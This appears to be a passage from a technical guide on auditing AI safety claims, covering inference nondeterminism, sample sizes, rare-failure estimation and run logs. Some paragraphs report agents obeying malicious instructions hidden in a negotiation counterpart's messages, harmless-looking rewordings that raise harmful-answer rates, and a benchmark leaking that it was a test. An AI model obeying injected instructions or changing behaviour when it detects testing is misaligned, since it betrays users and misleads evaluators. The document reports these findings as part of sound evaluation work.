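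Providers can also change the model, system prompt or serving software behind a product name without announcing it, so two requests sent a week apart may reach different systems.

Requests that look identical sometimes give the model different inputs. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that this changed the input when test runs continued past midnight. The date change alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between chips when they would otherwise have matched. An auditor who had saved only the user's message would probably have attributed the difference to the hardware.

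### What repeated runs have found

Auditors of commercial models usually can't see the chips, the precision or the batch size, so they have to measure the combined effect from outside. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) did this in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* with five hosted models, set to be as deterministic as the services allowed. They ran eight tasks ten times each. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs on every task. Individual answers changed far more than total scores. If someone had picked the best of the ten answers to each question, the score would have been up to 70% higher than if they had picked the worst. Atıl and colleagues could only speculate about the causes. The first version of their paper dates from 2024, so the figures may not describe current services.

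More recent models still vary from run to run. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani et al., 2025) ran 30 trials each of 12 models and of ten reasoning strategies, which are ways of prompting a model to work through a problem, on six tasks. On questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, so comparing one run of each would fail to put the better strategy ahead almost a quarter of the time.

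Potatmitis and colleagues then tested some of the strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Many of these strategies call the model repeatedly and build on its earlier answers, which gives small differences more chances to grow. The result suggests that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably remove variation, but it doesn't separate the effect of batching from that of other changes inside a hosted service.

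In their breakdown of the variance, differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores on individual questions, while the choice of task, system and question accounted for most of it. That 1% can still be enough to reverse the order of two closely matched systems, because the tasks and systems differed enormously, which made the total variation large. About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained, including run-to-run changes in answers to the same question.

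The Princeton University researchers have since extended the agent study they described to NIST. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), their conference paper, covers 15 models, the newest from mid-2026. The agents attempted each task five times. There were 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks with verified answers from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to 0 except for reasoning models, whose providers don't let users change it.

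Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently each agent succeeded or failed:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and an agent that completes every task in four attempts out of five are both 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. With only five attempts per task, the measure is rough, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, not 0.

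Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their approach varies more between attempts. Agents tended to use the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order, which makes it harder to audit how an agent reached its result. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge readers who found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of the paper, which they could do because the formula was public.

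Some of the variation may come from web pages or search rankings that changed between attempts. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, avoided this in a test of agents that negotiate for a user by having the other side follow fixed rules for its offers. Liu ran two models with three different seeds each. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, had overall success rates of 30%, 30% and 29%, but it obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the other side's messages at rates of 57%, 46% and 47%. Those rates came from only about a seventh of the scenarios, so a safety result can be much less certain than a steady overall score suggests.

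### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, so that they add the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. Such kernels are called batch-invariant. Only three operations needed the change: normalisation, which rescales the model's internal values; matrix multiplication; and attention, which combines information from different parts of the text. The other operations don't add up long lists of numbers, so they didn't need it.

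The main drawback of batch-invariant software is that it runs more slowly. A fixed order of operations that suits a large batch leaves cores idle when the batch is small, and the software can't use some of its fastest methods. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarises an experiment comparing the two versions. At temperature 0, the ordinary software produced 80 different completions of one prompt, and the batch-invariant version produced one. A speed test took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version, or about 62% longer.

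Developers of open-source serving software adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version released the same month for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. LMSYS ran 50 trials of several prompts in batches of varying size and content. The ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for the same text, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average with its two faster attention kernels. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

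vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode in another popular program. In November 2026 it was still in beta, and operators had to turn it on themselves. Its developers have tested it on large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, which SGLang's first version didn't support. The technique is therefore no longer limited to small models, although LMSYS measured its slowdown on one with only 8 billion parameters, and the cost for the largest commercial systems could be quite different.

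Batch invariance works only within one type of GPU and one version of the software, so a second auditor with different chips may still get different text. To address this, Cooper and colleagues used the same order of additions for matrix multiplication on every chip and only arithmetic that an international standard defines exactly. Across three models and four question sets, the outputs matched on all three chip types except on one problem, where an attention kernel they hadn't rewritten caused the difference. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier FP32 method by Yuan and colleagues. However, each model ran on a single chip, and they have not shown that the method works across chips from different manufacturers.

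Cooper and colleagues also describe LLM-42, a system that generates text normally, periodically checks it against a deterministic replay, and goes back to correct any mismatch. This slows down only the requests that need determinism, which would suit a commercial service where a few auditors need repeatable outputs but millions of customers don't.

Developers have their own reasons to build such tools. Reinforcement learning can become unstable if the software that writes the model's answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a training run in which the two sets of probabilities matched bit for bit. The run was 2.4 times slower than an ordinary one, but a developer that already accepts such a slowdown in training will find it easier to offer auditors a deterministic mode.

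### What a seed can fix

A seed makes the random draws repeatable, but the probabilities used with those draws can still change. In the earlier customer-service example at temperature 1, the boundary between escalating the case and asking for clarification was at 0.839. If the seed produces a draw of 0.838 and rounding moves the boundary to 0.837, the agent will ask for clarification instead of escalating, even though the seed and the draw are the same.

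Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured shifts in token probabilities in four models on several types of chip. The shifts were largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for tokens that were almost certain or almost impossible. A seeded run is therefore most likely to diverge where more than one token has a substantial probability, such as when the model could either refuse or answer.

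Random draws during sampling can also depend on the batch. LMSYS replaced the standard sampling function in SGLang with one that calculates the random numbers from the seed, so other requests can't affect them. Combined with batch-invariant kernels, this makes outputs repeatable at any temperature. vLLM's documentation gives an example at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed. Liu notes that without batch-invariant kernels, seeded sampling in vLLM is not bit-identical when the server batches requests.

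Most commercial providers' interfaces either have no seed setting or don't keep outputs the same when the provider changes its infrastructure, according to Potatmitis and colleagues. Even where a seed setting exists, it may do little to make outputs repeatable, as the earlier test with 50 identical seeded requests showed. An auditor should still record the seed, but shouldn't treat a mismatched output from a hosted service as evidence that someone altered the record.

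### Should auditors get a deterministic mode?

A regulator could require developers to give auditors a deterministic mode, with batch-invariant kernels, working seeds and a fixed type of chip. A second auditor could then rerun any transcript and expect the same text. A mismatch would indicate a real difference rather than noise, such as another model version, a changed system prompt or an inaccurate record. Incident investigators could also use the mode for the exact replays they need.

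A safety claim is about the service users get, which does not run in deterministic mode. The different order of additions will change some near-tied tokens, so a particular harmful answer might appear in the ordinary service and never in the deterministic one, or the other way round. But there is no obvious reason for rounding noise to make answers harmful more often than it makes them safe, so it should affect which requests fail more than how many do. The evidence for that is thin. When Cooper and colleagues compared their method with the FP32 method, accuracy was identical on both tests they report for one model and differed by one or two problems per test for another. However, both methods used high precision, and neither test was about safety.

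A more serious risk is that the audit mode could differ from the public service. A developer might run it with stricter safeguards or fail to keep it up to date, and the auditor would then get repeatable results about the wrong system. The requirement would have to cover the weights, system prompt, safeguards and temperature as well as the arithmetic.

People often use "deterministic" to mean temperature 0, which can hide failures. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer three times in ten at the product's normal temperature would give a single answer in a deterministic mode at temperature 0, most likely a safe one, and ten repeats would add no information. The auditor should be able to keep the normal temperature and use a different seed for each sample. The samples then vary as they would for users, and another auditor can still reproduce each one.

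The objection is a good reason not to base the verdict on the deterministic mode alone, but the mode is still worth having. An auditor can measure the failure rate on the ordinary service, repeat part of the test in the deterministic mode, and check whether the two rates agree within a margin fixed beforehand. If they don't, the auditor should judge the claim by the ordinary service's rate, and the developer has to explain the gap.

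The extra time would be modest for short prompts but not for agents. In the earlier example of 5,000 one-hour attempts, a 34% slowdown could add as many as 1,700 hours. With 20 sessions running at once, the work would take 14 days instead of about ten. Auditors could save time by using the mode only for a random subset and for disputed transcripts. Rerunning an agent would also require the recorded outputs of its tools.

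## Choosing how many samples to take

Each extra sample adds time and expense, but an auditor who takes too few can't tell whether a system is safe or just happened not to fail during the test. The number needed depends mainly on how rare failures are claimed to be and which requests the claim covers.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose an auditor takes *n* independent samples and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

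p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

| Samples, all without failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The developer in the earlier dispute had 300 outputs and no failures, so its bound was 0.99%, just low enough to support a claim of "fewer than 1%". A single failure would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 would need about 30,000 samples without a failure. These bounds also assume that the tester drew the prompts at random from the requests the claim covers.

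A test that allows no failures is hard on good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 samples without a failure only about 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures and still keep the upper bound below 1%:

| Failures allowed | Samples needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 5 | About 1,050 | 57% |
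| 10 | About 1,700 | 77% |

### Repeated attempts at one prompt

If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A prompt that fails 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. If each of the seven weak prompts in the disputed audit fails 30% of the time and the other prompts never fail, the developer had an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of seeing no failures with one output per prompt. That result would be fairly lucky, but not unlikely enough to justify suspecting the developer of hiding failures.

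The formula should be applied to each prompt's own failure rate, not to the average across prompts. Only 7 of the auditor's 300 prompts ever failed, and ten attempts at any one of those 7 would produce at least one failure about 97% of the time. For a prompt picked at random from the 300, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is therefore about 2.3%. Using the average failure rate of 0.7% gives 6.8%, which is too high.

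In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put 313 harmful requests to five small and medium-sized open models, without trying to bypass their safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One output at temperature 0 | 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
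| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

Some of the increase may come from the automated grader. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 outputs. Graders can be much noisier than that. When Larsen had a grader score pairs of identical responses, its verdicts differed on 0.4% of the pairs from one model and 3.6% of those from another. Those figures don't transfer directly, because that was a different grader with a three-way verdict. Still, an auditor who takes thousands of samples per prompt should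 have people read the flagged outputs.

### Variation between prompts and within them

The auditor's 3,000 outputs came from only 300 prompts, so they contain less information about harmful requests in general than 3,000 outputs from different prompts would. With *N* prompts and *K* samples of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × K)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true failure rate across prompts, and σ_w² is the average variance of the outputs within a prompt. Taking more samples per prompt shrinks only the second term.

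Both variances can be estimated from the disputed audit. A prompt with three failures in ten has an estimated variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 10/9, or 0.233. Seven prompts had that result and the other 293 had no failures, so the average over all 300, σ_w², is about 0.0054. The observed failure rates have a variance of about 0.0021 across prompts. Chance within prompts accounts for σ_w²/10 of that, or about 0.0005, which leaves about 0.0015 for σ_b².

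The auditor can now calculate an upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate of 0.7%. The result depends on the question:

| Assumption or question | Standard error | 95% upper bound | Below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 outputs are independent | 0.15 points | 0.95% | Yes |
| How often does the system fail on these 300 prompts? | 0.13 points | 0.92% | Yes |
| How often does it fail on the wider population of such prompts? | 0.26 points | 1.13% | No |

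The first calculation ignores how the failures cluster on a few prompts. The second counts only the variation within prompts, because a repeat of the test would use the same prompts. The third also allows for the chance that another 300 prompts would have included more or fewer weak spots. The developer's claim was about requests in a harmful category, so the third bound is the relevant one, and it doesn't support the claim.

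Even the two passing results are doubtful. All three bounds assume that errors are normally distributed, a poor approximation when only seven prompts ever fail. An exact binomial calculation for 21 failures in 3,000 independent outputs gives a bound of about 1.01%, not 0.95%. The 1.01% bound is also safe for the 300 fixed prompts, because uneven failure rates make the total number of failures less variable than a binomial count. The 0.92% bound is too low partly because the formula assumes that a prompt with no failures in ten samples can never fail, when its true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

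To bound the failure rate in the wider population, the auditor could start from the number of failing prompts. With 7 in 300, an exact upper bound on the share of prompts that fail this way is about 4.3%. If each of them fails 30% of the time, the overall rate could be as high as 1.3%. This bound relies on the 30% figure, but it avoids applying a normal approximation to so few failing prompts.

### Why more samples can't replace more prompts

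With the same variances and the same measured rate of 0.7%, the auditor could have designed the test differently:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total outputs | Upper bound for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1.13% |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 1.08% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 1.00% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.95% |

Taking ten times as many samples of the same 300 prompts would barely lower the bound, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 1.07%. Sampling 3,000 prompts once each, which keeps the total at 3,000 outputs, would lower it to 0.95%. These figures are still normal approximations, so they are better for comparing designs than for reaching a verdict.

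New prompts can cost much more than new samples, especially if experts have to write them or each one is a long task for an agent. With one sample per prompt, an auditor also can't distinguish a prompt that always fails from one that fails occasionally. An auditor who wants both a good estimate of the rate and a list of weak spots could take one sample from each of many prompts and ten from each prompt in a random subset.

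Taking more samples makes the score on a fixed set of test items more stable. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. Scores based on 32 samples per question were generally within about one percentage point of scores based on 64. Potatmitis and colleagues chose 30 complete runs for their study of reasoning methods because the 95% confidence interval was typically less than two points wide by then.

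Taking more samples from one version of a test can make the score more stable, but it cannot show how the score would change on another version. Zhu and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the same mathematics questions that handled the diagrams differently.

The choice of scaffold can limit a test of agents in the same way. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the things it ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of model and scaffold combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, because some models did better with one scaffold than another.

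Most benchmarks in the main set had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A developer that claims its model is safe in any agent therefore needs tests with several scaffolds, but one that makes the claim about a single product can test just the scaffold it ships. The study measured success at tasks, so the effect could differ in size for safety failures.

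Repeated samples are more valuable when the claim compares two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one. It estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if each model is scored separately with one sample per problem, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing results problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated samples as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. An auditor checking a claim that a new model is safer than its predecessor should use the same prompts for both models and sample each prompt several times.

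### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published a statistical guide, AI 800-3, that distinguishes between a score on a fixed set of questions and a prediction of the score on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. In the disputed audit, the 0.92% bound applies to the equivalent of benchmark accuracy, and the 1.13% bound applies to the equivalent of generalized accuracy.

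Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Evaluators often calculate a margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a clear lead on the benchmark's questions may not be enough evidence that a model would also do better on new ones.

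The guide's main proposal is to use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. For a single AI system, a simple version is

ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = a + u_i

where p_i is the chance of success, or of failure in a safety test, on question *i*. The term *a* reflects the system's overall level, and u_i is how much easier or harder question *i* is than average. The evaluator usually assumes that the u_i follow a bell curve and estimates its width from all the questions together. When that assumption is reasonable, the method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does.

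The method also separates variation in scores between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple data tables and one about logical validity. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but scores varied more from question to question. In a safety test, the same breakdown would help show whether a few prompts account for most of the failures.

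For rare failures, the extra precision depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption. Seven failing prompts are too few to test that assumption, and the most dangerous prompts are at the far end of the curve, where an error in its shape matters most. An auditor who uses a mixed model for a safety claim should therefore also report a simpler bound.

Neither NIST's guide nor NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guidance mentioned earlier, prescribes a number of samples. The NAAIMES guidance recommends several trials per item and a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. It also suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It is mainly about capability tests, so it is less useful for safety claims.

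### Are three samples per prompt enough?

Larsen's refusal study (published December 2025, revised October 2026) used five seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict changed between seeds on 5% of prompts at temperature 0 and 24% at temperature 1.

Larsen then treated the most common verdict for each prompt as the truth and checked how often a smaller sample from Llama gave the same verdict:

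| Samples per prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | All temperatures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for 95% agreement. The revised paper also varies the number by temperature, with one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones. It suggests ten when an evaluation mixes temperatures. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the small samples were drawn from the same 5 or 20 responses that defined the ground truth.

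The advice is reasonable for finding a model's usual response to a prompt, but a claim about rare failures concerns its unusual responses. If a prompt produces a harmful answer in 6 of 20 attempts and a refusal in the other 14, this method counts it as a refusal. It would count none of the 300 prompts in the disputed audit as failures, so the developer could report a failure rate of zero.

Counting every failure instead of taking the majority verdict removes that problem, but three samples per prompt would still miss many weak prompts. A prompt that fails 30% of the time would fail at least once in three samples about two-thirds of the time, so the auditor would expect to find four or five of the seven weak prompts. A prompt that fails 1% of the time would be caught only 3% of the time. Testing 900 different prompts once each would give a slightly lower upper bound on the overall failure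 rate (1.16%) than testing 300 prompts three times each (1.25%).

Some kinds of request also need more samples than others. Larsen used keywords to sort the prompts into categories and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. In the Llama results, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. An auditor could take extra samples in categories where verdicts often change, as long as the plan fixes the rule for adding them and the analysis weights each category properly.

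### When failures are too rare to test for

Some failures would be so harmful that a limit of 1% or even 1 in 10,000 would be far too lenient. To verify with 95% confidence that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

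*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level. It also rejected two ways around the problem, which were to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, and to run several separately written versions of the software on the assumption that they fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But confirming independence at such low rates would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

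AI developers sometimes combine a model that refuses dangerous requests with a separate filter that checks its answers. If each misses one harmful case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the pair will miss one in a million. But a request disguised as harmless research may get past both, so the auditor should measure the combined system's failure rate instead of multiplying the two rates.

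*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a similar conclusion about ultra-high reliability that Littlewood and Strigini reached in 1993. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

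If an auditor starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and then sees *n* samples without a failure, the chance that the next *n* samples will also contain no failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A million clean samples would therefore give the auditor only about even odds of seeing no failures in the next million. An auditor with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

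Language models are easier to test in bulk than aircraft. If each output cost one cent, the three million samples needed for a limit of one in a million would cost $30,000, and the three billion needed for a limit of one in a billion would cost $30 million. Popular systems also have far more opportunities to fail. With a million relevant requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean one failure a day on average and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

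### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Several recent methods are designed to estimate the rate of rare failures before they occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if no sample has shown it yet. The method converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. If the tail of the score distribution has the expected shape, the highest score rises by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

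For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Auditors could therefore use a test in which no prompt looked dangerous to predict that a larger set would contain a prompt that produces the behaviour for a user who keeps trying it.

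When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier than covering every harmful answer. Their forecasting method assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, but attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail.

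Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. They alter a model's internal activity to create a less safe version of it, sample from that version, and give each harmful output this weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If harmful answers have a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 20% in the unsafe version, 500 samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 of them. With an average weight of 0.0005, their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives back 0.01%. With ordinary sampling, 500 outputs from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers at all. Angell and colleagues found that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

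The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces one type of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may not reveal the error. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors don't have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting the sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful. Identifying those answers still requires the model's internal signals.

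Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request and estimated the failure rate for each. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's failure rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An auditor who spent the whole budget estimating the one-in-a-million rate would have missed most of the risk, which is another reason to test more prompts before taking more samples of each.

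*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One of its methods splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. If nine steps each have a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole series has a one-in-a-billion chance, but a tester can estimate each step from a modest sample. Parulekar and Liu tested this method only on very small models, with up to four layers, and only for the chance that a particular token would get the top score.

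Some of the older methods in the comparison returned zero when a search found no failures, and another tended to overestimate. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. In an audit of catastrophic risk, an overestimate may waste effort on a safe system, but an underestimate could help an unsafe system reach the public.

None of these methods gives the guarantee that a simple upper bound does, because each depends on assumptions that the auditor can't fully check at the failure rates that matter. An auditor can use them to find prompts that deserve more testing, or to challenge a developer's claim when the estimate is far above the claimed limit. If the estimate is below the limit but direct testing can't confirm it, the auditor should report the bound that the samples support. If a developer claims one failure in a billion and the auditor finds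 no failures in 30,000 samples, that bound is still 1 in 10,000.

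## Recording a run so that others can check it

A test can have enough samples and still be impossible for others to check because the auditor recorded too little about it. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) repeated a coding evaluation and compared it with an archived run from the same family of scripts. The archived files listed the temperature, the output limit and top-p (a setting that leaves out the least likely tokens), and all three matched the new run. But the files didn't identify the exact version of the model or the template that the software had wrapped around each prompt, so the researchers couldn't establish whether the two runs matched in those respects.

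### What a log should contain

The log is the auditor's record of everything that went into a run and everything that came out. These are its main fields:

| Field | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provider | Exact version, and the company serving it | Two auditors test different systems under one name |
| Date and time | Start and end, in universal time | Nobody can link a changed result to a change in the service |
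| System prompt | Full text, plus any template around it | A second auditor tests a model with different instructions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, output limit, and which were defaults | A difference in randomness looks like a difference in safety |
| Reasoning effort | Level requested | Longer reasoning looks like a better model |
| Seed | Value, or "not supported" | Nobody can attempt an exact replay |
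| Samples per item | Number planned and number obtained | Readers can't calculate the uncertainty |
| Retries and exclusions | Every one, with the reason | A tester can drop bad results unnoticed |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on | A result for the bare model passes for a result about the product |
| Scaffold and tools | Versions, and whether the agent had internet access | New agent software looks like a new model |
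| Code commit | Identifier of the exact version of the test code | A bug fix between two runs goes unnoticed |
| Grader | Model version, full prompt and rubric | A stricter grader looks like a less safe model |
| Transcripts | All inputs, outputs, tool replies and grader replies | Nobody can contest a verdict |

The date of a run matters because a provider can change a service without changing its name. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, where a new service replaced the old one in place. If an application hides which model it uses, an auditor can only record the application's name and the date. The provider also matters because, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, companies serving the same model may store its weights at lower precision or limit how much text it can read.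 The Network advises evaluators to try a few items first and investigate if the scores are far from published ones.

An auditor also can't assume that a service applied the requested settings. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) tested 20 models, nominally at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the sampling settings, and some retries of MiniMax M2.5 ran at temperature 1. The researchers recorded these exceptions with the individual results. A single log entry giving the temperature as 0 for the whole run would have been wrong for both models.

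The test software can affect the score as much as the model does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes two evaluations of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8, and they differed because the evaluators used different software to run the test.

Auditors need to record graders just as carefully, partly because a grading model can be withdrawn. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and other American civil society groups, draws on a test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. The alliance found the possible withdrawal of its grading model to be a significant operational problem and wants evaluators to plan for a replacement. An auditor who has kept the transcripts can have a new grader rescore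 the old outputs and see how often the two graders disagree.

*JudgeArena* (2026) describes software that saves a hash of the grader's prompts with every run. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and any change to the text gives a different one, so two auditors can compare hashes to check whether they used the same grading instructions. The auditor also has to keep the prompts, because they can't be recovered from the hash. The software also records when an answer hit the length limit, which is useful in a safety test because a grader may pass an answer that was cut off just before the harmful part.

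Full transcripts take up the most space in a log, but scores can't replace them. When the Princeton University researchers checked agents' transcripts from τ-bench against a list of rules, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which the final accuracy scores wouldn't have revealed. Tool replies belong in the transcript too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from the British and American government AI institutes, describes a problem with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later, and they would have had little chance of finding it in logs without the error messages.

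For the disputed audit of 300 prompts with ten samples each, the log entry for one failure might look like this (all the details are invented):

```
run:              07, final test
test item:        114 of 300
sample:           7 of 10
model:            assistant-2026-08-20, developer's API
time:             2026-09-14 14:03:12 UTC
system prompt:    launch-v3.txt, hash 9f2c41
sampling:         temperature 1.0 (default), top-p 1.0 (default),
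                  limit 2,048 tokens
reasoning effort: medium
seed:             not supported by provider
safeguards:       input filter on, output filter on
scaffold, tools:  none
test code:        commit 4be17a0
retries:          1 (timed out after 60 s, partial output kept)
excluded:         no
grader:           grader-2026-06-02, prompt hash c803d5
verdict:          failure (rubric 2b, usable instructions)
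transcript:       run07/114-07.json
```

The seed entry is worth having even though there is no seed, because a blank could mean that the auditor forgot to record one.

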